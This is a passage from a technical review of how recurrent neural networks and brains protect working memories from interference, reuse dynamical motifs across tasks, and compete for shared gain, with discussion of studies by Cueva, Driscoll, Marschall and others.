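Training can also produce codes that change over time. In *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables*, Cueva, Ardalan and colleagues (2021) trained networks of 100 recurrent units to remember the orientations of two lines. The network received the first line and, after a variable delay, the second line through the same 32 inputs. After another delay, it reported both orientations.

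A line turned by 180 degrees looks the same as before, so a natural way to store an orientation is as a position on a ring. Two orientations need two rings, and there are two obvious ways to combine them. One is the surface of a doughnut, which fits in three dimensions. Its rings around the central hole differ in length, so a change in one orientation affects how well the network can store the other. The alternative is to put each ring in its own plane, which takes four dimensions:

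(cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 2φ, sin 2φ)

Here θ and φ are the two orientations. Changing φ leaves the first two numbers as they were.

The trained networks used an arrangement close to the second one. Their activity filled about two dimensions after the first line and about four after both. At the end of the second delay, three principal components explained 74 percent of the variance and four explained 93 percent. Cueva and colleagues held one orientation fixed and varied the other. The directions for the first line were nearly orthogonal to those for the second, and the planes for one line stayed parallel whatever the other's orientation. The networks didn't have this structure early in training. The same structure developed with tanh and ReLU units, with different amounts of noise and with another learning algorithm.

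At any given moment, most units responded to only one of the two lines, as in explicit modularity, but units changed what they responded to between the two delays. During the first delay, the units that held the first line had strong, orderly connections from the inputs. Each input excited units with a similar preferred orientation and inhibited the others, so a new line could easily have overwritten the memory. By the second delay, the units that held the first line no longer had such connections, while the units that held the second line did.

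The network's weights were fixed after training, so only its activity can have moved. Cueva and colleagues describe the activity representing the first line's orientation as moving to another subspace while the network takes in the second line. Their comparison of the two delays doesn't show that this move was complete before the second line arrived.

### Networks that arrange objects by age

In an N-back task, a participant sees a stream of pictures and compares each one with the picture shown N steps earlier, so they must constantly add new items to memory and discard old ones. Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024), in *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*, trained networks on nine such tasks, one for each combination of N (1, 2 or 3) and the property compared (the object's location, identity or category). A pretrained image network processed each picture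 and passed the result to a recurrent network with 256 or 512 units. All the networks scored above 90 percent on familiar objects seen from new angles.

Lei and colleagues considered three ways the network could keep the pictures apart. It could give each position in the sequence a fixed subspace. It could give each age a subspace, so that every picture enters the same subspace and moves to the next whenever a new picture arrives. Or it could use a separate series of subspaces for every picture.

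In the first test, classifiers trained to read a property from the network's activity when a picture appeared did poorly on activity from one or more steps later. The code for the picture had therefore changed, which ruled out the idea that the network keeps each picture in a fixed subspace. In the next test, classifiers trained on one picture as it arrived worked almost equally well on pictures arriving at other positions in the sequence, so the network first encoded all new pictures in the same subspace.

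The researchers then looked for the rotation that best turned the classifiers from one step into those from a later step. The rotated classifiers were nearly as accurate as ones trained directly on the later activity. The rotation from a different picture of the same age also worked well, but the rotation from the same picture's next step did not. Each step of ageing thus has its own rotation, which applies to any picture of that age.

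This is good evidence for an arrangement by age, but weaker evidence that the network literally rotates its activity. Each property had only a few classifiers, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and some rotation will exactly match any two sets of directions that have the same angles among themselves. The fit therefore shows that the network preserved the relations between, say, the four locations, but not that it rotated the rest of its activity.

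Lei and colleagues also note that the subspaces for different ages may overlap, which could help explain why memory gets worse with more items. The separation is looser than in the two-line networks. Classifiers trained on arriving pictures became more accurate again at steps where the network had to respond, so the stored picture apparently returned partway to its original code when the network compared it with a new one.

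### Other ways to protect a memory

Zahorodnii, Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in working memory circuits*, asked which alternatives to rotation exist and which one the brain resembles. Their networks of 100 units had to remember a direction despite a distractor during the delay. Networks trained without distractors remembered the direction to within 10 degrees when nothing interrupted them, but failed when a distractor appeared. Learning to remember therefore does not by itself teach a network to protect its memory from new input.

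The researchers also designed networks by hand, each using one solution. All were based on a ring attractor, a circuit in which units with similar preferred directions excite one another and units with different ones inhibit one another. A bump of activity can then stay in one place on the ring and mark the remembered direction.

| Solution | How it protects the memory | Preferred directions after the cue |
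|---|---|---|
| Gating | Input passes through a layer of gate units, which the memory ring inhibits once it is active | Stay the same |
| Strong attractor | Connections within the ring are much stronger than those from the input | Stay the same |
| Reshuffled tuning | Each unit prefers one direction in the input and a randomly shifted one in memory | Change by widely varying amounts |
| Inverted tuning | 55 percent of units keep their preference and 45 percent reverse it | Stay the same or turn by 180 degrees |

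Inverted tuning applies the mechanism of stable and switching neurons to a circle of directions. With f = 0.45, the formula gives a cosine of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and an angle of 84 degrees. This matches the design, in which the input's effective influence on the memory falls to about a tenth of its original strength. The small majority of stable units is useful because it determines which of two competing bumps survives after the cue.

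Networks trained by gradient descent combined a static solution, strong internal connections, with a dynamic one, a change in the units' preferences. In one example, the pattern of connections within the memory had a strength of 0.044, and the matching pattern from the input had a strength of 0.02 during the cue, or 45 percent of the internal strength. By the end of the delay, the units' preferences had changed so much that the same input weights had an effective strength of only 0.001, or about 2 percent of the internal strength. Across thousands of hand-designed networks, performance was good whenever this final ratio was below 25 percent, whether through the static solution, the dynamic one or both. Gating can be added to any of these mixtures.

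So a network does not have to learn one particular solution. Units in the trained networks mostly changed their preferences by varying amounts and did not form the two clear groups that Libby and Buschman found in mice.

### Comparing the solutions with monkeys

Zahorodnii and colleagues compared their models with recordings from the medial superior temporal area of macaques, which processes visual motion and also holds directions in memory. 63 neurons in one experiment and 64 in another had a preferred direction during both the cue and the delay. Many of these neurons kept the same preference during the delay and many reversed it, while few shifted it by an intermediate amount, as inverted tuning predicts.

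They then compared whole populations, including neurons with a preference in only one of the periods. They measured the difference that remained after rotating a model's activity to match the recordings as closely as possible. The model that combined gating with inverted tuning was closest in both experiments. Its distance was 0.13 in the first, where noise in the recordings alone would give about 0.11, and 0.20 in the second.

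Behavioural data also support combining inverted tuning with a gate. In an earlier study, monkeys remembering a location made more errors when a distractor appeared 45 degrees away than when it appeared 135 or 180 degrees away. Inverted tuning alone predicts the opposite, because a distant distractor strengthens the bump of activity formed by the inverting units. Adding a gate corrects the prediction. The gate units that have just passed on the cue are still active, so a nearby distractor can pass through them before the memory ring shuts them down.

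This combination is plausible, but the evidence comes from several sources. The behavioural data are from other monkeys, which remembered locations rather than directions of motion. The neural analysis covers only the cue and the delay after it, so it does not show what happened to the memory when a distractor appeared. Zahorodnii and colleagues also acknowledge that another region, such as the prefrontal cortex, might have stored the directions the monkeys later used, instead of this area.

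It is also unclear when the protection begins. *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in artificial and biological neural networks* (Zahorodnii, Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the brain may protect memories even when no distractor is expected, but the networks in the study resisted distractors only after training with them. Recordings from animals that had never faced distractors in the task would help test this.

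### New input still biases human memory

If the memory code were perfectly orthogonal to new input, what people see during a delay should not bias their memory in any particular direction. Kular and Serences (2026), in *Memory recall errors reflect interacting sensory and mnemonic representations*, tested this in four experiments. Participants remembered the orientation of a striped patch for three seconds and then turned a line to match it. In the first two experiments, the distractors had no dominant orientation, so they could make recall less accurate but not bias it in a consistent direction.

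The third and fourth experiments, with 24 and 17 participants, used a tilted bar as the distractor. On some trials participants could ignore the bar, and on others they had to report which way it briefly turned. Recall shifted towards the bar's orientation, and the shift was much larger when participants had to process the bar. Ignored bars had a small effect in the third experiment and a negligible one in the fourth. Processing the bar also had a larger effect when the remembered patch was noisier, although this was statistically significant only in the fourth experiment.

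These biases are evidence against complete protection on these trials, but they are compatible with a partial rotation. Suppose a person remembers an orientation of 0 degrees and sees a bar at 45 degrees. Orientations repeat every 180 degrees, so we double the angles, which puts the memory at (1, 0) and the bar at (0, 1). If the memory code has turned by 84 degrees, about 10 percent of the bar's signal still leaks into the memory, because the cosine of 84 degrees is about 0.1. The result is (1, 0.1), which points 5.7 degrees from the original memory. Halving the angle again gives a bias of about 2.9 degrees.

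Kular and Serences offer another possible explanation, that processing the bar puts it into memory too and the bias comes from two memories interacting rather than from a sensation disturbing a memory. Behaviour alone also cannot show where in the brain this happens. *Distracted but not defeated* (Wennberg, Adam and Serences, 2025) describes a continuing debate over whether early visual areas transform the memories they store to limit interference or frontal and parietal areas take over storage.

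Letting two remembered items influence each other may help a network that has to compare them. When Cueva and colleagues added noise while training the two-line networks and also required them to report whether the second line was clockwise of the first, the two subspaces became less orthogonal. The reported orientations were biased away from each other, as they are in people who perform a similar task. Networks trained without the comparison had no such bias, so the bias need not be a failure of protection.

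### Rotation in the motor cortex

Neuroscientists also use the term "rotational dynamics" for something else. While a monkey reaches for a target, the population activity in its motor cortex follows curved paths, as if it were turning around a circle. In two dimensions, a simple version is

dx/dt = −ωy, dy/dt = ωx

where ω is the speed of turning. The activity keeps moving, and its changing position helps produce the changing commands to the muscles. In the mouse experiment, the thing that turns is the axis that separates A from X. It turns once, and its new direction protects what the cortex has stored.

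One kind of rotation does not imply the other. If activity follows the same loop after A and after X, with a constant offset between the two paths, the activity turns but the axis that separates A from X stays fixed. Conversely, switching neurons can turn the axis while the average activity over all trials stays still. Both rotations occur if the same rotation acts on the activity for A and for X, since the difference between them then turns as well. A quarter turn that stopped at the right moment would move a memory away from its sensory axis.

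The motor cortex has a closer parallel to the protected memory. When a monkey prepares a reach, neural activity there lies mostly along directions orthogonal to the directions it occupies during the movement, so the monkey can hold a plan without carrying it out.

### Evidence from separate tasks

In these studies, the main evidence about separate tasks comes from the N-back networks, some of which Lei and colleagues trained on all nine tasks. The researchers trained classifiers to read an object's properties during one task and tested them during another. The classifiers transferred well in plain recurrent networks, so the tasks shared subspaces, but they transferred poorly in two types of gated network.

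Lei and colleagues conclude that gated networks use largely task-specific subspaces. That fits the results, but the classifiers could also have failed because the signal that identified the task shifted the average activity, even if the direction of the code stayed the same.

The networks trained to compare only one property, such as location, tended to lose the others, while those trained on all three also kept the irrelevant ones. Classifiers could read these irrelevant properties with more than 85 percent accuracy. Flesch and colleagues' rich networks, by contrast, mostly discarded the irrelevant feature in each context, so training on several tasks does not always compress the code this way.

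The rotations in the N-back networks separate older pictures from newer ones within a sequence, while the tasks differ in where the network represents the same information. None of these results shows a network rotating one task's activity to keep it from interfering with another's. Rotation can still matter for multitasking, since several tasks may need to hold an item while new input arrives and could reuse the same dynamics to do it.

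## Dynamics that several tasks share

If two tasks require a network to remember a direction, it can use the same memory for both, as long as it performs one task at a time. Driscoll and colleagues worked out how recurrent networks do this. They call the reusable parts dynamical motifs, which are recurring patterns in how activity changes over time, each carrying out one step of a computation.

### Valleys, hilltops and grooves

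A fixed point is a state of activity that stays the same as long as the inputs do. A stable fixed point is like the bottom of a valley, because activity that starts nearby moves towards it. An unstable one is like a hilltop between valleys, and acts as a decision boundary because a small push in either direction determines which valley the activity ends up in.

A single number x can have both kinds. Suppose x changes at the rate

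dx/dt = x − x³

The state does not change if it starts at exactly −1, 0 or 1. From 0.1 it rises towards 1, and from −0.1 it falls towards −1, so 0 is the boundary between the starting points that lead to 1 and those that lead to −1. Versteeg and colleagues describe a similar system that stores one bit. A strong enough input pulse moves the state across the boundary, and it stays on the other side after the pulse ends.

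A ring attractor is a set of stable states that form a circle. If a small disturbance pushes the network's activity off the circle, the activity returns to it. If the disturbance moves the activity along the circle, it stays at its new position.

### Finding and following fixed points

Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on 15 of the 20 tasks used by Wang's group. They encoded each stimulus as two numbers per modality, which could not represent two stimuli in one modality at once, so they dropped the five tasks that required this. Within each period of a task (context, stimulus, memory or response), the inputs are constant apart from noise. With the noise removed, each period has its own set of fixed points.

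To find them, the researchers searched for states h that minimise

q = ½‖h − F(h, u)‖²

where u is the input and F(h, u) is the state one step later. They accepted values of q from 10⁻¹⁵ up to 10⁻³. At the upper end the state still moves by about 0.045 per step, so some of their "fixed points" are really places where activity changes slowly. They then calculated what happens to small displacements from each point. A displacement that shrinks at every step indicates a stable direction, and one that grows indicates an unstable direction. Along a ring attractor, displacements keep roughly the same size.

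Next, they changed the input from one task's to another's in steps of 5 percent and searched for fixed points again at each step. If the fixed point nearest to the network's activity moved smoothly and kept its stability, they counted the motif as shared. If it jumped or changed stability, they counted two motifs. A count of two is less certain, because they followed only the straight path between the two inputs, and the fixed points might connect smoothly along another path.

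### One angle in two tasks

MemoryPro and MemoryAnti are versions of the Go and Anti tasks in which the network has to remember the stimulus before it responds. Suppose the stimulus is at 90 degrees in both tasks.

Before the stimulus appears, the network's activity settles at a stable fixed point in the middle of a ring of fixed points. The inputs are the same as in the later memory period, so the ring already exists, but the activity isn't on it yet.

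The computations for MemoryPro and MemoryAnti diverge when the stimulus arrives. For inputs between those of the two tasks, the network has two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. The context input shifts the unstable point, so the activity moves to one stable point in MemoryPro and to the other in MemoryAnti. Adding a constant input of 0.1 to the equation for x has the same effect. The unstable point moves from 0 to about −0.1, so a state that starts at 0 goes to the upper stable point. An input of −0.1 sends it to the lower one. In both cases the stable points move by only about 0.05.

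After the stimulus, both tasks use the same ring to store the direction of the response. For a stimulus at 90 degrees, the activity sits at the position for 90 degrees in MemoryPro and 270 degrees in MemoryAnti. The network has therefore already reversed the direction in MemoryAnti and doesn't need a separate memory for that task.

During the memory period, the ring lies at a right angle to the output weights, so the network can hold the direction without responding. When the fixation input switches off, the ring rotates towards the output. If it turns by 30 degrees, a readout that was perpendicular to its plane picks up to half of the signal, since sin 30° = 0.5. In a network trained only on MemoryPro, the researchers found a ring at every step between the memory input and the response input, which suggests that the same ring stores the direction and drives the response.

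### What fifteen tasks shared

Most of the fifteen tasks shared at least one motif with another task.

| Motif | What it does | Example of tasks that share it |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of stable points | Stores a direction | Decisions between successive stimuli in modality 1 and in modality 2 |
| Two stable points | Stores a category | Category match and category non-match |
| Unstable point | Pushes activity away from the category boundary | Category match and category non-match |
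| Plane of stable points | Stores a stimulus along with its strength | Decisions that ignore one of two modalities |
| Rotation of the ring | Starts a delayed response | MemoryPro and MemoryAnti |

In the category tasks, the network stored which half of the circle the first stimulus fell in and discarded its exact direction, which the tasks did not require.

The context input selects among the motifs partly by setting where the network's activity starts. When the researchers presented the same stimulus in different tasks, the activity started closer together and moved in more similar directions at the next step for pairs of tasks with similar computations, such as the two category tasks. In DelayAnti, the network responds away from a stimulus that stays visible, and in ReactPro it responds towards a stimulus immediately. The activity in these two tasks started far apart and followed different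 stable points. But the context input also stays on during the stimulus and shifts the fixed points, so this comparison doesn't show how much the starting position matters by itself. In some networks, the context input also made the activity respond more strongly to the relevant modality.

Distances and angles varied continuously across pairs of tasks, rather than dividing the pairs into those that share dynamics and those that don't. Two tasks can therefore use similar dynamics without having exactly the same fixed points.

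### Clusters, lesions and new tasks

When units can't have negative activity, separate motifs tend to occupy separate groups of units. Two non-negative activity patterns are orthogonal only if no unit is active in both, because their dot product has no negative terms to cancel the positive ones. Changes around a raised baseline can still be orthogonal within the same units, but the baseline requires activity, which Driscoll and colleagues penalised during training. With tanh units, negative terms can cancel positive ones, so motifs don't need separate groups of units to be orthogonal.

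The researchers also searched for fixed points in the lesioned networks. With the delayed-response cluster silenced, the ring hardly rotated towards the output, which explains why the network could no longer respond correctly after a delay. Silencing a cluster for anti stimuli barely changed the fixed points in MemoryPro. However, the match between motifs and clusters is approximate, because the boundaries between clusters depended on an arbitrary threshold and the researchers silenced two neighbouring clusters together in two of the six example lesions.

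Reuse also explains why networks already trained on DelayAnti and MemoryPro could learn MemoryAnti through its context input alone. They reused the stimulus dynamics of DelayAnti and the ring from MemoryPro.

Other networks had learned MemoryPro and DelayPro, its version with a visible stimulus, but no anti task. They learned MemoryAnti slowly and unreliably. When they succeeded, the new context input had created a new fixed point for the anti stimulus, while the network still used the old ring for memory. A context input can therefore create new dynamics even when all the recurrent weights are frozen, so learning a task this way does not prove that the network reused its old dynamics. Fast learning and matching fixed points are better evidence of reuse.

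### Comparing dynamics without fixed points

Following fixed points takes a lot of work and misses motifs that don't have them. Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) compares two networks without relying on fixed points. For each network, it combines each state with earlier ones and fits a matrix that predicts the next combined state. It then looks for the rotation or reflection that makes the two matrices most alike, and the remaining difference is the score. If the activity in two networks goes round the same circle, by 10 degrees per step in one and 20 in the other, the paths have the same shape but the matrices differ.

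In the compound-task test by Guilhot and colleagues, which had 72 networks in each condition, DSA ranked the networks correctly. It was also the only one of the three measures for which networks with more similar dynamics had more similar accuracy, although its scores explained only about 12 percent of the variation. DSA distinguished no overlap in training from partial and full overlap, but did not reliably separate different amounts of partial overlap.

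The researchers also applied DSA to Mamba, a newer design for processing sequences. Most trained Mamba networks had dynamics much like those of untrained ones, which suggests that they learned these simple tasks mainly in the layers that read out the recurrent activity. The researchers consider this result exploratory.

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, show that neither a low nor a high DSA score settles whether two systems perform the same computation. Consider these two systems:

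x → 0.9x + y, y → 0.5y

u → 0.9u, v → 0.5v

Setting u = x + 2.5y and v = y turns the first system into the second, so they are the same system in different coordinates. But a rotation never changes the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is 2.06 for the first system and 1.06 for the second. No rotation can make the matrices match, so DSA measures a difference. DSA can also wrongly match two different systems, because a rotation may align their matrices without corresponding to any valid relabelling of the states.

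Godara and colleagues propose allowing only alignments that come from such a relabelling. Their method recognised systems related by a known change of coordinates when DSA did not, but in these tests they had supplied a family of candidate changes that included the correct one. The ranking of the compound-task networks is still useful evidence because it matched a prediction made beforehand. However, a DSA score alone is not enough to establish that two tasks share a motif.

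### Recombining dynamics by changing the weights

In Driscoll and colleagues' networks, the context input shifts the activity while the weights stay fixed. In brains, chemicals such as dopamine can also change the strength of connections. Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, imitated this with a small network that adjusts the recurrent weights of a larger one:

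W(t) = Σ sₖ(t) ℓₖrₖᵀ

Each product ℓₖrₖᵀ is a simple pattern of connections, and the small network sets its strength sₖ between 0 and 1.

In a simplified linear version, activity along one pattern decays with a time constant of τ/(1 − s). If τ is 10, the time constant is 20 when s is 0.5 and 100 when s is 0.9. With the same connections, activity can therefore fade quickly in one task and persist long enough to serve as a memory in another.

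Costacurta and colleagues trained the pair of networks on DelayPro, DelayAnti and MemoryPro, then froze the larger network and trained only the smaller one on MemoryAnti. Only the smaller network received the context input, so the new task had to reuse the larger network's connections. This worked more consistently than retraining the input weights of an ordinary network with similarly simple connections, even though the ordinary network had more weights to adjust. But the retraining changed weights that the first three tasks also relied on, so the result is evidence of reuse, not of protection for the earlier tasks. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (Shan, Minni and Duncker, 2025) uses similar components for tasks learned in sequence.

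### Does the choice of tasks make reuse inevitable?

One objection is that the networks' common parts are unsurprising, because the 15 tasks were built from common parts such as memory, categories and reversed responses. Driscoll and colleagues also think the structure of the tasks probably produced the motifs, though they add that gradient descent may have contributed. They ruled out a shortage of units as the explanation, because networks nearly ten times larger and free of noise still shared motifs.

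*The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs* (Turner and Barak, 2023) used simpler tasks to test how training affects shared dynamics. Each task had its own input and output, with no context input. The tasks required different kinds of dynamics, such as fixed points, repeating cycles or a line of stable states. When training ignored the output of the inactive task, pairs of tasks shared their dynamics so closely that, in nearly all networks, a linear classifier could not separate their activity. Even a cycle and a pair of fixed points occupied similar regions.

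Turner and Barak argue that stable states form one after another during training. Once the first has formed, the recurrent connections pull activity from both tasks towards it. If the network can reduce the error on both tasks there, training does not push it to form another.

Sharing mostly disappeared when the inactive task's output had to be zero. If both tasks settled at the same state h, task B's output w·h would be the same during both, but it has to be zero during task A and is usually nonzero during task B, so the network needs separate states. When Turner and Barak removed this requirement from networks that had already learned separate states, further training did not merge the states. Sharing is therefore a tendency of training from scratch.

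Other work also suggests that training is a cause. *KPFlow* (2025) attributes the low-dimensional dynamics that gradient descent produces to both the network's structure and the task. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) found that all their standard networks solved MemoryPro with a ring attractor, across four scales of initial weights. They then trained another network with a penalty for activity that could predict a standard network's activity. It solved the task without a ring, using a code that kept rotating during the delay. It did better than the standard networks when noise was high and the delay long, but worse when the delay was short. The task therefore doesn't require a ring, and rings appear regularly partly because ordinary training favours them. These networks learned one task each, so we don't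 know whether such rotating codes would also be shared between tasks.

The objection still applies to the evidence from brains. Tafazoli and colleagues studied monkeys that switched between tasks designed to have parts in common. Osako and colleagues found that mice reused one subspace for successive stimuli and another for different kinds of memory, but within a single task. These studies show that brains can reuse parts when tasks allow it, but not how often they do so when tasks have less in common.

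Even related tasks may benefit from some separation. *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment* describes networks that used lines of stable states to add up evidence when answering many questions about cause and effect. Lines for questions about the same cause lay closer together, which let the networks reuse dynamics. The study suggests that this distance is a compromise, since lines that are too close would let one question interfere with another.

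## Competition between tasks whose subspaces are nearly orthogonal

Two tasks can interfere with each other even if they share no dynamics and their activity lies in orthogonal subspaces. In a recurrent network, activity passes through each unit's activation function before it feeds back, and this can couple the two subspaces.

Two tanh units are enough to show the effect. Suppose task A contributes an input of 2 to unit 1, and task B a weak input of 0.1 to unit 2. Unit 2 responds with about 0.1, whatever the input from task A. Now rotate both inputs by 45 degrees, so that task A contributes (1.41, 1.41) and task B contributes (−0.07, 0.07). The inputs are still orthogonal, but task A's input pushes both units towards their upper limit, where a small change in input has only about a fifth of its usual effect. Task B's signal along its own direction falls from 0.1 to 0.02. So although implicit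 modularity is a rotated version of explicit modularity, the two don't protect tasks from interference equally well in a nonlinear network.

Marschall, Clark and Litwin-Kumar (2026), in *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection*, worked out the consequences for a network with many tasks. They built the connections from a formula instead of training them, so they could calculate how large networks behave.

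### A network built as a sum of tasks

The building block is a matrix mnᵀ, which measures the population activity along a direction n and feeds the result back along a direction m. Each task has a small number R of these blocks, two in the main examples, and the full weight matrix adds up the blocks of all P tasks:

W = Σ Dₚ (mₚ₁nₚ₁ᵀ + mₚ₂nₚ₂ᵀ)

The sum runs over the tasks p, and Dₚ is the strength of task p. A "task" here is only a pattern of dynamics, such as a repeating cycle or a pair of stable states, with no stimulus or response.

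Within a task, the dot products between the n and m directions form a small matrix A, which determines how the task's activity evolves. Two of the examples were

A₁ = [0.8, −0.4; 0.4, 0.8] and A₂ = [0.5, 0.3; 0.3, 0.5]

where the semicolon separates the rows. A₁ turns the activity as it feeds back, which produces a cycle. A₂ strengthens it along one line, which produces a stable state at each end. The directions of different tasks are random and independent, so in a network of 10,000 units their cosines are typically about 0.01.

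If κ is the activity in one task's subspace, and time is in units of a single unit's time constant, then

dκ/dt = −κ + gDAκ

The first term makes the activity decay and the second replenishes it. The gain g is the average slope of the activation function across all units. For the S-shaped function in this model, g = 1/√(1 + πv/2), where v is the variance of the units' inputs. The gain is 1 when the network is silent, 0.62 when v is 1 and 0.37 when v is 4.

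Activity in every subspace adds to v, and the same g appears in every task's equation. Strong activity in one task therefore weakens the feedback that sustains activity in the others, even when the tasks' directions are exactly orthogonal.

In a linear network, g is always 1 and orthogonal tasks evolve independently. But a linear network couldn't perform either example task, because its activity would die away or grow without limit except at one exact setting. In a nonlinear network, the falling gain stops this growth, which makes stable cycles and pairs of stable states possible. The tasks compete because they all depend on the same gain to limit their activity.

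### Why only one task survives

Let S be the largest real part of any eigenvalue of A. S measures how strongly a task's feedback sustains the task's activity, and it is 0.8 in both examples. A task's activity grows when gDS is above 1 and shrinks when gDS is below 1.

In one simulation, the cycle had a strength D of 2 and the pair of stable states a strength of 2.2, so DS was 1.6 and 1.76. Both tasks grow at first because the gain is close to 1. The cycle stops growing when the gain falls to 0.625, since 0.625 × 1.6 = 1. The pair of stable states is still growing at that point, since 0.625 × 1.76 = 1.1, and settles when the gain reaches 0.57. For the cycle, 0.57 × 1.6 = 0.91, so its activity then shrinks by about 9 percent per time constant until it is gone.

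When Marschall and colleagues made the cycle the stronger task, it won instead. Activity in the other subspace first moved towards one of its two stable states, as it would if the network had only that task, and then decayed once the cycle had grown. Adding units would not prevent this, because the gain equation does not depend on network size. When tasks are equally strong, small random differences determine which one wins, though both may stay active for a long time first.

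Earlier work had found the same limit in networks with a single set of dynamics. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, showed that if all the connection values come from one Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the network can have at most two stable fixed points, however many directions its connections use. They also found that a network can avoid this limit if its units are divided into groups with different connection statistics, which gives each group its own gain.

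For example, suppose half the units have a feedback strength of −4 and reach their limits early, while the other half have a strength of 5 and reach theirs late. Near zero activity, both gains are 1 and the average feedback is (−4 + 5)/2 = 0.5, so small disturbances die away. Further from zero, the gains might be 0.1 and 0.6, making the average (−0.4 + 3)/2 = 1.3, so activity grows until the second group also nears its limits. The network therefore has three stable states, one at zero and one on each side. Beiran and colleagues proved that with enough groups, a network can approximate any dynamics in its subspace.

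Groups of specialised units could therefore let different tasks in a recurrent network have different gains, which orthogonal subspaces alone cannot do.

### What happens when there are many tasks

The small overlaps between task directions hardly matter in a network with two tasks and thousands of units, but they add up when there are thousands of tasks. If each of P tasks in a network of N units leaks about 1/√N of its activity into a given direction, with random signs, the total leak is about √(P/N). With 10,000 units, that is 0.1 for 100 tasks and 0.5 for 2,500 tasks. Adding units shrinks the leak toward zero only if the number of tasks grows more slowly than the number of units.

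Marschall and colleagues simulated this by making one task strong enough to beat any other single task, then adding more and more tasks with random dynamics. Activity in the strong task's subspace declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply at a P/N of roughly a quarter. The strong task still dominated when there were 500 tasks, but no task dominated when there were 2,500.

Beyond the drop, the network is in what they call the spontaneous state. Each task's activity is weak and fluctuates irregularly, driven by leaks from all the other tasks. The gain is nearly constant, because it averages over many tasks and no longer follows any one of them. A cycle still appears as a noisy oscillation, and a pair of stable states as slow drift along the line between them, but the network cannot sustain a regular cycle or stay in one of the two states.

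The number of tasks, P, matters partly because each new task has the same strength as the old ones. The typical size of a connection is proportional to √(P/N) × D, so adding tasks also strengthens the connections overall, and networks with strong random connections are known to become chaotic. In the public reviews of *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection*, an eLife reviewer pointed out that the transition would not depend on P if one weakened all the tasks to keep the overall strength constant. The result is therefore mainly a limit on how many tasks can keep their full strength.

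Another reviewer asked whether the network runs out of directions. Each task in these simulations needs four directions, two for m and two for n, so N units have room for only N/4 tasks with linearly independent directions, which is close to where the drop occurred. But the theory predicts that a stronger task can dominate at a higher P/N, so P/N = 1/4 is unlikely to be a general threshold. The reviewer also asked more broadly how much of the effect comes from overlaps and how much from the gain, which remains an open question.

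### Selecting one task by strengthening its connections

A network in the spontaneous state can still perform any one of its tasks if that task's strength D increases enough. In the simplest case, the task takes over when gDS exceeds 1. If the gain g is 0.5 and S is 0.8, D must exceed 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5. Each task has its own threshold, which rises with the number of tasks in the network.

| State | Activity in task subspaces | Activity of single units | Dimensions of population activity |
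|---|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | None | None | None |
| Spontaneous | Weak and noisy for every task | Irregular, with almost no relation to any one task | Grow with the number of units |
| Chaotic, task selected | Strong and regular for the selected task, weak for the rest | A mixture of the selected task and irregular fluctuations | Few, whatever the number of units |
| Nonchaotic, task selected | Strong and regular for the selected task only | Follows the selected task | Only those the task uses |

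The network is quiescent when all its connections are weak. As one task's strength increases from the spontaneous state, the network passes through the two selected states in turn. Just above the threshold, single units are noisy but the task's activity is not, because it combines thousands of units whose fluctuations average out.

Marschall and colleagues emphasise that the required change is small, which is true of the connections but not necessarily of D. With 2,500 equally strong tasks, one task makes up about 1/√2,500, or 2 percent, of the size of a typical connection, so even doubling its strength barely changes the weight matrix. But in one set of simulations, they raised D from 2 to as much as 4.25. If P/N is small, the network can sit just below the threshold for many tasks, and a smaller increase in D is then enough.

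It is less clear how a brain would change D for one task. Marschall and colleagues suggest fast changes in synapses, chemicals such as dopamine, or loops through the thalamus, a structure that exchanges signals with the cortex. One reviewer objected that synaptic changes and chemicals usually scale all of a neuron's connections, which is not the same as scaling mnᵀ. Loops through the thalamus avoid this problem, because if a thalamic unit receives cortical activity through the weights n and sends its output back through m, changing that unit's gain scales exactly mnᵀ.

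Networks can learn to use this kind of control. In the paired networks of Costacurta and colleagues, the smaller network scales each block of the larger one's connections. They trained such a pair to measure a time interval and reproduce it as a steadily rising output. When they held one of the three scaling signals fixed, the network could no longer adjust how steeply its output rose. Scaling blocks can therefore control a network's dynamics, but the experiment did not test whether it resolves competition between tasks, because the blocks did not belong to separate tasks.

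Brain activity that fills many dimensions in a recording could come from the spontaneous state, or from a network that switches between tasks and uses only a few dimensions for each. In a simulation that switched among 150 tasks, the number of dimensions rose more slowly with recording time than in the spontaneous state. This difference may be hard to use with a single recording, because the speed of the rise also depends on how long each task lasts.

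### Why an input along the task's subspace does not select it

In most trained networks, a context input selects the task while the weights stay fixed. Marschall and colleagues tried the same in their model by adding a constant input along one of the cycle's m directions. It did not select the cycle. With an input I, the equation becomes

dκ/dt = −κ + gDAκ + I

The input shifts the activity but does not change D or A. It also increases the variance of the units' inputs, which lowers the gain g and weakens the feedback the input was meant to engage. The strongest input tested has a variance of 2.25, which would reduce the gain of an otherwise silent network from 1 to 0.47.

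A reviewer noted that Marschall and colleagues tested only this direction, while theory predicts that the network amplifies inputs along n. Beiran and colleagues' equations suggest that an input along n wouldn't work either, because in a network with a single gain it also adds a constant term and lowers g. But Marschall and colleagues did not simulate such an input, and the reviewer is right that context inputs do switch tasks in trained networks.

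The difference probably comes from the groups of units. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (2025) describes a hand-built network of 30,000 units in three equal groups. One group receives the stimuli and maintains the decision, while the other two carry information from the stimuli to the decision. The context signal acts on these two groups, so it can change the gain of each pathway separately.

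Training can also produce such groups. In *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* (2023), the stimulus and output weights were random and fixed, and only the context and recurrent weights were trained. The network still developed non-random groups of units, and the context selected the relevant stimulus by gating these groups. Marschall and colleagues suggest that context inputs in trained networks may work by changing the gains of task-specific groups.

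### How far the result applies

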